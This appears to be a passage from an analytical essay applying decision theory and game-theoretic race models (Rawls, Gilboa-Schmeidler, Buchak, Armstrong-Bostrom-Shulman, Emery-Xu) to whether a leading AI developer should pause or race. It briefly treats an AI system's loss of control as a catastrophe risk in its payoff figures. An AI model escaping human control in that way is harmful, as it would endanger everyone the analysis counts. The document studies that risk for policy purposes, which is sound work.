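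Another participant in the discussion pointed out that developers can keep their techniques secret while their general capability is public. AI labs are closer to this than to total secrecy. They hide unreleased models, but outsiders can test the published ones, and a leader that ignored the results would be discarding evidence. Rival American companies could be level with each other at any time. China is much less likely to have secretly caught up, because its published models trail by months and its labs have a fraction of America's computing power, but the leader cannot rule it out.

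### When philosophers defend worst-case reasoning

The best-known public rule for acting under uncertainty is the precautionary principle, which comes from environmental policy. Boyer-Kassem's *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* compares two of its standard wordings. Under the Rio Declaration, which a United Nations conference adopted in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The Wingspread Statement goes further by calling for precautions when an activity threatens health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect.

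The Wingspread wording seems to favour a pause, since building powerful AI is an activity that threatens human lives. Critics of the principle object that precautions have dangers of their own. A pause might let a more reckless developer take the lead, so a leader that took precautions against every serious threat would have to both pause and continue.

Philosophers who defend worst-case reasoning usually limit it to certain situations. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society without knowing what place they would have in it. He thought they would use maximin, but only because their choice was unusual. They had no reliable probabilities, they cared little about gaining more than the minimum they could secure, and the other options had outcomes they could hardly accept. Gardiner used these conditions in 2006 for what he called the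 core precautionary principle. He added that the outcomes must be realistic, so that a far-fetched disaster can't justify a precaution.

Worst-case reasoning requires that probabilities be unreliable, and the range of estimates shows that this is easier to establish for the danger of AI than for the size of the leader's lead. If a leader should use worst-case reasoning for only one of them, this is a reason to choose the danger.

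Rawls's condition about gains is a serious problem for precautionary racing. A leader that races secures 80 points and gives up the 6 more it would probably get from a 3-month pause. Those 6 points mean that the risk of catastrophe falls from 20 to 14 percent. If the catastrophe killed everyone, that reduction would be worth about $200 trillion to Americans alone at the value of life that Jones used. A leader could dismiss the gain as unimportant only by ignoring most of the people who would benefit.

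Racing avoids a rival's victory, but it still carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, which the leader could hardly accept. A leader that expected a rival's victory to bring permanent tyranny might call that unacceptable too, but Rawls's conditions do not determine which of two unacceptable outcomes to avoid.

A pause meets these conditions somewhat better, at least for someone who cares little which lab wins. That person gives up little of value by pausing, and the catastrophe it makes less likely is clearly unacceptable. But a pause by one leader cannot secure a minimum either. The risk of catastrophe is still 14 percent if the leader stays ahead, and the full 20 percent if a rival overtakes it. Rawls's argument would apply best to a joint halt by all developers, if they could enforce one.

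Gardiner's requirement that outcomes be realistic excludes only some of the reasons people give for racing. A 1-month margin is realistic between two American companies but less so between the United States and China. A loss of control over AI seems realistic enough to count, judging by surveys of AI researchers.

*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim that his core precautionary principle matches people's intuitions about the main cases, and argues that a handful of precautionary practices from navigation match them better. It also denies that anyone can rank such practices from weak to strong. If that is right, there may be no general answer to whether racing or pausing is more precautionary.

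Another approach is to ask who would bear the risk and whether they agreed to it. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar (2023), in *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle*, consider precaution obligatory when someone imposes a risk on others without their consent, but not as a general rule. Most of the people a catastrophe would harm never agreed to the race, while losing first place would mainly hurt the company's own investors and staff, who chose to take part. This gives a company a reason to be more cautious about safety than about its lead.

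Buchak reaches a similar conclusion from a principle about choosing for other people. She argues that when we don't know how much risk someone would accept, we should assume they are as averse to risk as a reasonable person could be. Her example is a driver who finds that the back seatbelts in a shared car are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to take them without working seatbelts, but not to fix the belts first and arrive late.

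The comparison with a pause is imperfect because a pause can leave the public relying on a rival's safety work, whereas the driver's delay cannot put the passengers into a more dangerous car. When the leader is a state, the public also has a stake in who wins, so the government cannot treat losing first place as a risk only to itself.

### Between the worst case and the average

A leader may want to give bad outcomes extra weight without ignoring everything else. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a simple way to do this, by averaging the best and worst payoffs of each option:

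H = α × worst payoff + (1 − α) × best payoff.

The weight α, between 0 and 1, measures the decider's pessimism. When α is 1, the rule becomes maximin. With second place at 90, a 3-month pause scores 86 − 14α and a 6-month pause scores 90 − 18α, while racing always scores 80. The leader takes the 6-month pause if α is below about 0.56 and races if it is higher. With second place at 40, the leader races if α is above about 0.17.

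Hurwicz's rule uses only each option's best and worst outcomes, which leads to strange choices here. A leader following it would never choose the 3-month pause, except possibly when α is exactly 1 and racing is not an option, because the two pauses then tie. The 4-month margin has no effect on the choice, although a leader with that margin would keep its lead through a 3-month pause and lose it in a 6-month one. The value of α is also hard to defend, since no evidence could show that a leader's pessimism should be 0.5 rather than 0.6.

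The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler (1986) suggested a rule that makes more use of what the decider knows. Their paper, *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, begins with an experiment proposed by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. People are equally willing to bet on either colour from a given urn, but they prefer to bet on the urn whose mixture they know. No single set of probabilities can explain this, because the two colours in the unknown urn would each need a probability below one half.

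In Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation, people have too little information about the unknown urn to settle on one probability, so they consider a set of them and judge each bet by its lowest expected value. If C is the set of probabilities that a decider considers possible and u is the payoff, an option is worth

J = the smallest expected value of u over every P in C.

The rule reduces to ordinary expected value if C contains a single probability, and to maximin if C contains every possible probability. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences meet a short list of conditions chooses by the lowest expected value across some such set. One condition is that a person who finds two bets equally good never thinks it worse to hedge by mixing them.

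Suppose the leader thinks its chance of being overtaken during a 3-month pause is between 10 and 40 percent. With second place at 90, the pause is worth at least 86 − 0.4 × 14, or 80.4 points, so the leader pauses. If the range went up to 50 percent, the pause could be worth as little as 79, and the leader would race. In general, the leader pauses only if the whole range lies below the break-even probability.

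The leader can also use a range for the danger. The table gives the highest chance of being overtaken that the leader can include in its range and still take the 3-month pause. The second row assumes, as before, that racing carries a risk of 10 to 50 percent and that the rival runs the same risk.

| Risk of catastrophe when racing | Second place worth 40 | Second place worth 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be 20% | 11% | 43% |
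| Anywhere from 10% to 50% | 33% | 75% |

Uncertainty about the margin makes this leader less willing to pause, and uncertainty about the danger makes it more willing. The rule lets it account for both, in proportion to how little it knows about each. This seems a better form of caution than maximin, which treats a 1-month margin the same way whether it is likely or barely possible. A biased decider can still stretch the range as easily as it can change a single estimate, but an outsider can ask what evidence puts 75 percent inside the range.

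Buchak's own alternative is for people who do have probabilities and still want to give more weight to bad outcomes. She rejects maximin as unreasonable, because it gives no credit to the chance of doing well. In her rule, the decider starts with the worst payoff of an option and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance of getting at least that improvement. For a cautious person r(p) is smaller than p. For an option with only two payoffs, the value is

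worst payoff + r(p) × (better payoff − worst payoff).

With r(p) = p^2.5, a person gives the worse half of outcomes 82 percent of the weight, which is close to the limit of what Buchak considers reasonable caution. In her climate example, this person prefers strict limits on emissions, while someone who maximises expected value prefers unrestricted industry. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that this kind of risk aversion supports the precautionary principle better than a dislike of unknown probabilities does.

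The result for a leader depends on where it applies the extra weight. With second place at 90, the 3-month pause is worth 86 with a probability of 80 percent and 72 otherwise. Its value under this rule is 72 + 0.572 × 14, almost exactly the 80 that racing gives, so the pause no longer has the clear advantage it had in expected value.

Those payoffs already average over the chance of a catastrophe. If the leader applies the weights to the final outcomes instead, the worst outcome is a catastrophe, which racing makes more likely. Racing is then worth 57.2 points and pausing 63.5. An equally cautious leader is therefore undecided when worried about a thin margin but clearly prefers to pause when worried about a catastrophe. If second place is worth 40 points, the leader races either way, by 80 to 62.9 using the averaged payoffs and by 57.2 to 50.0 using the final outcomes.

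## What better information about the margin is worth

A leader unsure of its margin can try to learn more before deciding whether to pause. It could test its rivals' models more thoroughly, estimate how much computing power they have, or negotiate for outside inspectors in everyone's labs. Each of these takes money or time, so the leader has to judge how much the information would improve its decision.

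Decision theorists call this improvement the value of information. It is the expected result of choosing after learning something, minus the expected result of choosing without learning it. In the running example, it is measured in points.

### Why free information cannot hurt a lone decider

A leader that learns something can always ignore it and do what it would have done anyway. For a decider that maximises expected value, free information therefore never has a negative value. If e stands for a possible piece of evidence, a for an option and u(a) for its payoff, then

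Σ P(e) × max over a of E[u(a) | e] ≥ max over a of E[u(a)].

On the left, the leader picks the best option for each piece of evidence it might receive, while on the right it must pick a single option for all cases. The left side cannot be smaller, because the leader could pick that same option every time. It is larger only if some piece of evidence would change the choice.

Leonard Savage and the statistician I. J. Good each proved this, according to Graves's *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, which extends the result to uncertain evidence. The extension matters here because reports about a rival are rarely conclusive. Frank Ramsey, in an unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson, in a 1931 paper, anticipated Good's 1967 proof. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) considers Hosiasson's paper neglected.

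The proof assumes that the decider has definite probabilities. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the result does not carry over to deciders with imprecise beliefs, including leaders that follow Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule of judging each option by its lowest expected value. Suppose such a leader values second place at 90 and is sure that a 3-month pause carries a 20 percent chance of being overtaken, so it plans to pause. An informant then gives it one of three equally likely reports, and the leader has no idea how the reports relate to the margin. Whichever report it hears, the chance of being overtaken could now be anything from 0 to 60 percent. The pause could therefore be worth as little as 77.6 points, so the leader chooses racing, which is worth 80, although it expected 83.2 from pausing before it heard the report. It would avoid this if it could commit in advance to ignoring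 the report. The result depends, as the paper acknowledges, on how such a decider should plan a series of choices, which is disputed.

### Knowing the margin exactly

In the running example, a leader that knew its margin would race if it were 1 month, pause for 3 months if it were 4, and pause for 6 months if it were 9. Before learning which case it is in, it can expect

0.2 × 80 + 0.4 × 86 + 0.4 × 90 = 86.4.

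| | Second place worth 40 | Second place worth 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Best choice without information | Race, 80 | 3-month pause, 83.2 |
| Expected value if the leader knows its margin | 86.4 | 86.4 |
| Value of the information | 6.4 | 3.2 |

The second row is the same for both leaders because a leader that knows its margin is never overtaken, so how bad second place would be doesn't matter. The information is worth twice as much to the precautionary racer, because it gives up more safety when it does not know its margin. It gains 6.4 points from knowing, as much as it would if the risk of racing fell from 20 to 13.6 percent with no delay. Any leader that values second place below 70 would race without the information, so it gains the same 6.4 points.

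These values change little if the leader can choose a pause of any length. The leader then gains 6.5 points from knowing its margin if second place is worth 40, and 4.3 points if second place is worth 90.

### A test that is sometimes wrong

No real test reveals the margin exactly. A more realistic test might show only whether the margin is under three months, and be right 80 percent of the time in either case.

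Take the leader that values second place at 40. The test reads "wide" in 68 percent of cases, 64 of them correctly and 4 of them wrongly. After that reading, the chance that the margin is really 1 month falls from 20 to about 6 percent, which is below the break-even probability of 11 percent, so the leader takes the 3-month pause. After a reading of "thin", the chance rises to 50 percent and the leader races, as it would have done anyway. The test is therefore worth

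0.64 × 6 − 0.04 × 48 = 1.9 points.

When the test is two-thirds accurate, a "wide" reading leaves a chance of exactly 11 percent that the margin is thin. If its accuracy is between 50 percent and two-thirds, the leader races whatever the reading, so the test is worth nothing.

| Accuracy of the test | Value if second place is worth 40 | Value if second place is worth 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 0 |
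| 70% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 80% | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| 90% | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 4.8 | 1.6 |

The leader in the last column already plans to pause, so only a "thin" reading can change its plan, and only if the test is at least 75 percent accurate.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to a test's worth, because the two kinds of error do such different amounts of harm. When second place is worth 40, a test that never raises a false alarm but misses half of the thin margins is right 90 percent of the time and worth nothing. A test that misses 5 percent of the thin margins and raises a false alarm for half of the wide ones is right only 59 percent of the time, yet it is worth 1.9 points, as much as the test that is right 80 percent of the time.

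A precautionary racer should therefore measure its lead in ways that seldom miss a close rival, even if they often raise false alarms. Comparing its own unreleased models with its rivals' published ones tends to miss close rivals, because it makes rivals look further behind than they are.

### Pausing in stages

A leader can also start a short pause, watch its rival, and extend the pause only if the rival is not about to catch up. In the running example, a 1-month pause is safe because the margin is at least that long. Suppose that at the end of the month the leader gets a signal, right 80 percent of the time, of whether the rival is about to catch up. If the signal indicates that it is, the leader resumes development. Otherwise, it extends the pause to a total of three months.

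If second place is worth 40, this plan is worth 82.6 points, compared with 82.2 for stopping after one month regardless and 81.9 for taking the 80 percent test first and then choosing between racing and a 3-month pause. If second place is worth 90, the plan is worth 84.2, one point more than a fixed 3-month pause.

The gains are small because the signal is often wrong. With a perfect signal, the plan would be worth 85.2 points whatever the value of second place. If second place is worth 40 points, the signal must be right at least 77 percent of the time to help. That is more than the two-thirds needed when the leader's alternative was to race, because the alternative is now to stop after one month, which is already better than racing.

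A leader that uses a staged pause needs enough warning to restart before its rival catches up. If the warning comes w months before the rival draws level and the leader needs R months to return to full speed, the leader stays ahead only when w is at least R. R could be short for a company that keeps its research staff and computing power together during the pause, but it could be months for one that has rented out its chips or moved its researchers to other work.

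The warning time is harder to get. The most visible signal is a rival's new release, which can come long after the rival built the model. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety work and refinement before it released GPT-4. If a rival did the same, a leader that watched only that rival's releases would learn six months late that it had been overtaken. In the running example, where a rival that gets ahead stays ahead, such a late warning is worthless.

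Releases may become less informative as AI takes over more of the research. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed the question, half expected labs to keep models capable of AI research internal and a fifth expected public deployment. Some of the others pointed to pressures the other way, such as insider leaks and the commercial need to sell new capabilities. Outsiders know especially little about systems that companies use only internally, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

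Fudenberg and Koh calculate how far a rival could get in secret. Suppose that two firms have agreed to advance only as fast as safety research does, at a fraction g of full speed, and that each sees the other's progress after a lag of L months. A firm that breaks the agreement gains a lead of

L × (1 − g)

before the other notices. With a 6-month lag and safety research at half of full speed, that is a 3-month lead. If the honest firm has stopped completely, the cheat gains the full six months. They argue that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by admitting an outside evaluator such as METR, an organisation that tests what frontier models can do.

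### What changes when a rival learns too

Good's argument assumes that learning a fact changes nothing else. *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* points out that this fails when the decider has competitors, since they may change what they do when someone investigates. A rival that knows a leader is watching for signs of its progress has a reason to hide them. If both sides learn the size of the gap, each can also respond to what the other now knows, and both may end up worse off.

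Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, gave an early mathematical account of this. In their model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

c − s,

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A successful winner gets 1, and a disaster gives everyone 0. When another team wins successfully, a loser gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. This is the same idea as second-place value, so an enmity of 0.6 corresponds to the running example's 40 and an enmity of 0.1 to its 90.

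The parameter μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is 0.5, a weak team that takes no precautions can beat the strongest team taking full precautions. If μ is 4, cutting corners rarely changes who wins.

Armstrong and colleagues compare three conditions. In the first, no team knows any capability, including its own. That sounds odd, but they think AI researchers in 2013 were in roughly this position, because they knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. Each team has a 1 in n chance of winning, and if it lowers its safety by a small amount ε, it raises that chance by about ε/μ. The gain from winning instead of losing is s × e, while the extra danger costs ε/n. These balance when

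s = μ / (e × n),

or at full safety if that is more than 1.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses

s = x / (e × n − e + 1),

again up to a maximum of 1. Strong teams can afford more safety because they expect to win anyway, and weak teams cut corners.

When every capability is public, only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. The runner-up can win only by lowering its own safety to s − Δ, which is also what winning would then be worth to it. Losing is worth (1 − e) × s. The runner-up is indifferent when these are equal, so the leader can hold it off with

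s = Δ / e.

With an enmity of 0.6 and a gap of 0.3, the leader takes half of the possible precautions and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If the gap is 0.6 or more, the leader can be completely safe.

Averaging over all the capabilities that two teams might have, the formulas give these risks of disaster.

| Enmity | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
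|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (second place worth 0) | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.6 (second place worth 40) | 1 | 17% | 58% | 48% |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0% | 21% | 27% |
| 0.1 (second place worth 90) | 1 | 0% | 39% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0% | 10% | 5% |

Surprisingly, the teams are always safest when they know nothing, a result Armstrong and colleagues call the curse of too much information. A team that does not know whether it is strong or weak has no special reason to take risks, but a team that learns it is weak does, and so do two teams that learn they are close.

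Letting teams know everyone's capabilities, rather than only their own, can raise or lower the danger, depending on factors such as how much capability matters (μ) and how hostile the teams are. If capability matters a lot, public knowledge is more dangerous. With private knowledge, the winner takes a large risk only if all n teams happen to be weak, and the chance of that falls in proportion to 1/μⁿ as μ grows. With public knowledge, it is enough for the top two teams to be close, and the chance of that falls only in proportion to 1/μ. If capability matters less and the teams are not very hostile, public knowledge can be safer.

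By the formula s = Δ/e, lowering e should also make public knowledge less harmful. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add a pledge to the same model, under which the winner gives away a share of its profits. If firms pledge half and value the donated money at 80 percent of their own profits, an enmity of 0.6 falls to an effective 0.33. At a gap of 0.3, the leader then takes 90 percent of the possible precautions instead of 50 percent. They find that firms rarely want to back out of the pledge after learning each other's capabilities, although a winner with enormous power might break its promise.

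### How decisive the race is

In Armstrong and colleagues' model the team with the higher score always wins, however narrow its advantage. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop this assumption. Two states race to build a powerful military technology, and each again has a net performance k equal to its capability minus its safety. The chance that state i beats state j is

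e^(m × kᵢ) / (e^(m × kᵢ) + e^(m × kⱼ)),

where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718 and m is the decisiveness of the race. When m is 0, performance has no effect and each state wins half the time. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning when m is 1, 65 percent when m is 6 and 88 percent when m is 20. Gan's κ does the same job in his model of AI companies, but he measures leads in months, so the two scales do not convert directly.

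More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because each precaution a state skips improves its chance of winning more. If m is close to 0, both states take every precaution, whatever they know.

Emery-Xu and colleagues show that whether public or private knowledge is more dangerous depends on the decisiveness, m. They simulate the race with μ at 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, so each state values a rival's safe victory at a tenth of its own. The race is riskier when each state knows only its own capability if m is below 6, and riskier when both capabilities are public if m is above 6. It is never riskier when neither state knows any capability than when each knows only its own.

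Under these payoffs, public knowledge of the margin can raise or lower the risk of disaster. If two states discover that they are exactly level, each chooses a safety of 2/(decisiveness × enmity), capped at 1 (full safety). At a decisiveness of 6 this is 37 percent, which leaves a 63 percent chance of disaster. At a decisiveness below about 2.2, even level rivals take full precautions.

If both sides learn that the gap is 0.96, about two thirds of the largest possible, the leader takes full precautions and wins 83 percent of the time. The laggard still chooses a safety of only about 30 percent, hoping for a lucky win, and the chance of disaster is 12 percent. So public knowledge of a large gap increases the leader's caution much more than a hostile laggard's. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related analysis of international races, is more optimistic about laggards, finding that a laggard will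 wait to use a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader, provided that hostility is only moderate or the laggard is weak.

When decisiveness is extreme, the difference between public and private knowledge can disappear. The model then reduces to that of Armstrong and colleagues, whose formulas, for these parameters, give a risk of about 49 percent whether knowledge is public or private, compared with 20 percent if neither state knows anything. The advantage of secrecy in a decisive race therefore depends on the parameters, and a policymaker should not read the threshold of 6 as a fact about AI.

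If the model is extended so that the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, as in Gan's model of AI companies, each state benefits less from its own precautions and takes fewer of them. The risk then rises somewhat in all three conditions.

A small experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), gives some evidence of how people respond to knowing their position. It paired participants who repeatedly chose between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe one of 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves brought a larger immediate payoff but raised the player's own chance of a setback, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent. Participants who were behind chose the unsafe move more often than those who were ahead. When both players had just played safe, each step of lead cut the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. The opponent's last move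 had the strongest influence, and participants tended to answer an unsafe move with one of their own.

The researchers found these results in an exploratory analysis, after the data failed to support their preregistered hypotheses. The effect of being ahead was significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113), and it did not hold for players who had just made an unsafe move. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. Still, the pattern is a reason to doubt that telling a laggard it is behind will make it more careful.

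Information about the technology can have a similar effect to information about a rival. In Roussel and colleagues' model, states race more readily if they are confident that superintelligence is possible. Moderate uncertainty about whether it is possible makes a pause rational in more cases, because neither side is sure that a sprint would succeed.

None of these models contains a leader that can pause and resume. Each state or team fixes its safety level once, so none can promise to slow down if the other does. If developers can watch and respond to each other, openness has an advantage that the models leave out. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that when the danger is moderate, firms can keep each other to a safe pace only if the lag in seeing hidden progress is short enough. But they also call transparency "double-edged", partly because a firm that expects to see its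 rival stop may wait for the rival to stop first.

### Who gains when a leader learns its margin

Good's theorem applies only to the decision-maker's own expected utility. When a leader learns its margin, what it then does also affects the public and the rival, who may have preferred what it would have done without knowing.

The running example can show this under two assumptions. The public values either lab's safe victory almost equally, so second place is worth 90 points to it. The rival is as self-interested as the leader, so second place is worth 40 points to the rival. The table gives the change in each party's expected points when only the leader gets the information. In the last row, the leader initially gives a 1-month margin only a 10 percent chance, so it would pause without a test.

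| Leader and what it learns | Leader | Rival | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values second place at 40 and would race; learns its exact margin | +6.4 | +2.6 | +6.4 |
| The same leader; takes the 80% test | +1.9 | +3.5 | +3.5 |
| Values second place at 90 and would pause; learns its exact margin | +3.2 | −9.0 | +3.2 |
| Values second place at 40 and would pause; takes the 80% test | +2.8 | −4.3 | −0.4 |

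Everyone gains when the information leads the leader to pause instead of race. Even a rival that stays in second place benefits, because it is less likely to suffer a catastrophe. With the imperfect test, the public gains more than the leader, because it loses less when a wrong reading lets the rival overtake. The public therefore has a reason to pay for better measurement of the margin even when the leader does not think it is worth the cost.

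A rival loses when a leader that was going to pause learns that its margin is thin and keeps going. The public can lose as well. In the last row, a "thin" reading raises the chance of being overtaken to 31 percent, which is too high for the self-interested leader to pause but still low enough for the public to want it to. Better information about a rival most clearly benefits everyone else when the leader is racing as a precaution.

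The table assumes that the rival learns nothing. If the rival also learns the margin, the result depends on how close the two are and how decisive the race is. The gap between the United States and China seems wide enough that publishing good estimates of it would probably reduce the danger, since the leader could relax, although a hostile laggard might take more risks. American companies are often within weeks of each other and are mostly improving a technology they already know how to build, and Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races of that kind to be decisive. An accurate public ranking could push these companies to cut corners unless they had agreed on a common pace. In that case, each would need to see the others' progress to know that they were keeping to it.

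## How a fast takeoff changes the price of a misjudged lead

So far, an American AI company a few weeks ahead of another has gained little more than a slightly better model to sell. The same few weeks could matter far more during a takeoff, when AI would be doing much of the work of improving AI. A leader that paused too long would then fall further behind and have less time to catch up. But racing would also be more dangerous, so a fast takeoff does not necessarily make it the better choice.

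### Converting months into capability

Suppose a rival follows the leader's path exactly, L months later. If capability doubles every D months, the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^(L/D).

| Rival's lag | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.06 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 3 months | 1.2 | 1.7 | 8 |
| 9 months | 1.7 | 4.8 | 512 |

The leader's margin is the same across each row because the rival always needs L months to reach the leader's present capability. Only the consequences of losing that margin change. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, a firm that secretly broke an agreed slowdown could gain three months before anyone noticed. That would put it ahead by a factor of 1.2 if capability doubled every year, and by a factor of 8 if capability doubled every month.

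The factors depend on how one defines capability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. This length had doubled about every seven months for six years, so a model three months ahead could do tasks about 1.3 times as long. That did not necessarily make it 1.3 times as useful to a business or an army. The factors therefore show how a gap in capability grows with the speed of progress, but not how much harm the gap does.

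Growth can also feed on itself, if better AI speeds up the research that produces its successor. In the simplest case, a system that is twice as capable also has twice the percentage growth rate. Capability then follows the curve

capability = k / n,

where k is a constant and n is the number of months until the curve rises without limit. A rival L months behind has n + L months to go, so the leader is ahead by a factor of 1 + L/n. A three-month lag is a factor of 1.25 when the leader is 12 months from that date, 2 when it is three months away and 4 when it is one month away.

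Economists and AI researchers led by Tom Cunningham of METR use the term "intelligence explosion" only for growth in which capability would reach infinity in a finite time. No real system could get that far, since it would run short of chips or electricity first, but it might follow the curve long enough to turn a small lag into a large gap in capability.

### Less time to recover

In the running example, a rival that passes the leader stays in front. In reality the leader might catch up if it has more computing power or better researchers. Suppose it would move along the same path s times as fast as the rival. If the rival is d months ahead, the leader needs

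d / (s − 1)

months to draw level. A leader that is 50 percent faster makes up a one-month deficit in two months, however steep the path is. Whether it has two months depends on when it made the mistake.

The table follows a leader with a three-month margin that pauses for four months, one month too long, on the self-feeding curve.

| Months the leader has left when it pauses | Leader's advantage at that point | Rival's advantage when the leader resumes | Months the rival then has left |
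|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.25 times | 1.09 times | 11 |
| 6 | 1.5 times | 1.2 times | 5 |
| 3 | 2 times | 1.5 times | 2 |
| 1 | 4 times | No limit | 0 |

Misjudging the lead with 12 months left puts the rival 9 percent ahead, and a faster leader has plenty of time to recover. With three months left, the leader catches up only as the rival finishes, and with one month left it never catches up.

These figures also assume that the leader knows it has fallen behind. OpenAI once held back GPT-4 for six months. If a rival did the same with six months of takeoff left, a leader that watched only public releases would not learn about the model until the race was over.

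### What speed does to the break-even probability

In the running example, a leader that values second place at 40 should take the 3-month pause only if its chance of being overtaken is below 11 percent. A fast takeoff could lower the value of second place, because the rival might extend its lead before the former leader could catch up. If that value fell to 10, the leader would get 0.8 × 10 = 8 points after being overtaken. Its loss from pausing too long would rise from 48 to 72 points, and the break-even probability would fall to 6/78, or about 8 percent.

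But a pause might also do more good. In Gan's 18-month takeoff, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, so safety work done just before then could protect against much of it. Suppose the 3-month pause lowers the risk of catastrophe from 20 percent to 8 percent, instead of to 14. The gain from a successful pause doubles to 12 points, and the break-even probability rises to 12/84, or 14 percent. The leader is then more willing to pause than in the slower case.

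| Second-place value | Pause lowers the risk to 14% | Pause lowers the risk to 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 43% | 60% |
| 40 | 11% | 20% |
| 10 | 8% | 14% |

A fast takeoff makes the leader less willing to pause if the loss from being overtaken grows faster than the gain from safety work. When the value of second place falls from 40 to 10, the loss grows by half. For the leader to be as willing to pause as before, the gain from pausing must also grow by half, which means the pause must lower the risk to 11 percent.

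A fast takeoff could also make racing riskier, as Rendall and colleagues expect. If anyone who raced ran a 40 percent risk of losing control of its AI, and the pause cut that risk by three tenths, to 28 percent, the break-even probability of being overtaken would be 18 percent, even with second place worth only 10. First place is worth less when the winner is more likely to lose control, so the leader has less to protect by hurrying.

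In Gan's model, however, a month's delay is worth less in a shorter takeoff, because each month of exposure to existing models is more dangerous. This objection is serious if a lab stops training new models but keeps running its strongest one throughout the company, and weaker if the lab also restricts that model's use while it does the safety work.

An earlier paper, *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), modelled how a race's length affects safety. Players must complete a fixed number of steps to win a large final prize, and they earn a small benefit in each round. Safe players pay a cost and advance one step per round. Unsafe players advance s steps but have a probability p of a setback that wipes out their winnings. The researchers simulated a population whose members tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

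In a short race, where the final prize outweighs the income along the way, safety is better for everyone when p > 1 − 1/s. Players adopt it on their own only when

p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If unsafe players move 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. When p is between them, everyone would do better if all were safe, but players tend to become unsafe. With p at 60 percent, unsafe players dominate a short race, while safe ones dominate a long race because the steady income is worth protecting.

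A fast takeoff resembles the short race because it makes the final prize large relative to a lab's earnings from today's models. Han and colleagues also found that more caution can lower total welfare in both long and short races, so they warned against regulating before knowing how long the race will be. The players in their model never learn who is ahead, so it explains why a short race tempts everyone to cut corners but not whether a particular leader can safely pause.

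### When in a takeoff to pause

A leader that pauses early loses little if it has misjudged its lead, because the rival gains little and the leader has time to recover. But an early pause may achieve less, because researchers would be studying systems much weaker than the dangerous ones, with weaker AI tools to help them.

Gan's figures allow a rough comparison of early and late pauses. Suppose a pause at the start of the takeoff cuts all later danger by 30 percent. A pause at month 15 can affect only the remaining three quarters of the danger, so it must cut that by 40 percent to do as much good. The later pause is therefore better for safety if the work done during it is over a third more effective. That seems plausible if researchers by then can study systems close to the dangerous ones. It also fits the AI Futures Project's view that time is most valuable late in the takeoff. In the last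 weeks, though, a pause comes too late to affect most of the danger.

The best time for safety work is therefore shortly before the most dangerous stretch, which is also when a lost lead is hardest to regain. In the earlier table, a leader with three months of lead left that pauses a month too long has almost no chance to recover. If it pauses for two months, it resumes a month ahead of its rival, with a third more capability.

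A leader can make a late pause less risky by measuring its lead beforehand, while mistakes still do little harm. It can also avoid using up its lead on early pauses that achieve little. But if it saves its whole lead for a late pause and then finds that the rival is closer than it thought, it has lost the chance to do even the early safety work. A leader very unsure of its lead might do better to take a short pause early, in case its lead later proves too small for one.

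### How fast AI research is speeding up now

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which researchers spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives their plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times.

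At twice the old pace, a three-month lag covers what used to be six months of progress. If a rival started three months behind and kept to the old pace, it would be nine months behind after half a year, and Anthropic could pause for much longer without being overtaken. If the rival had sped up as much as Anthropic, the lag would still be three months.

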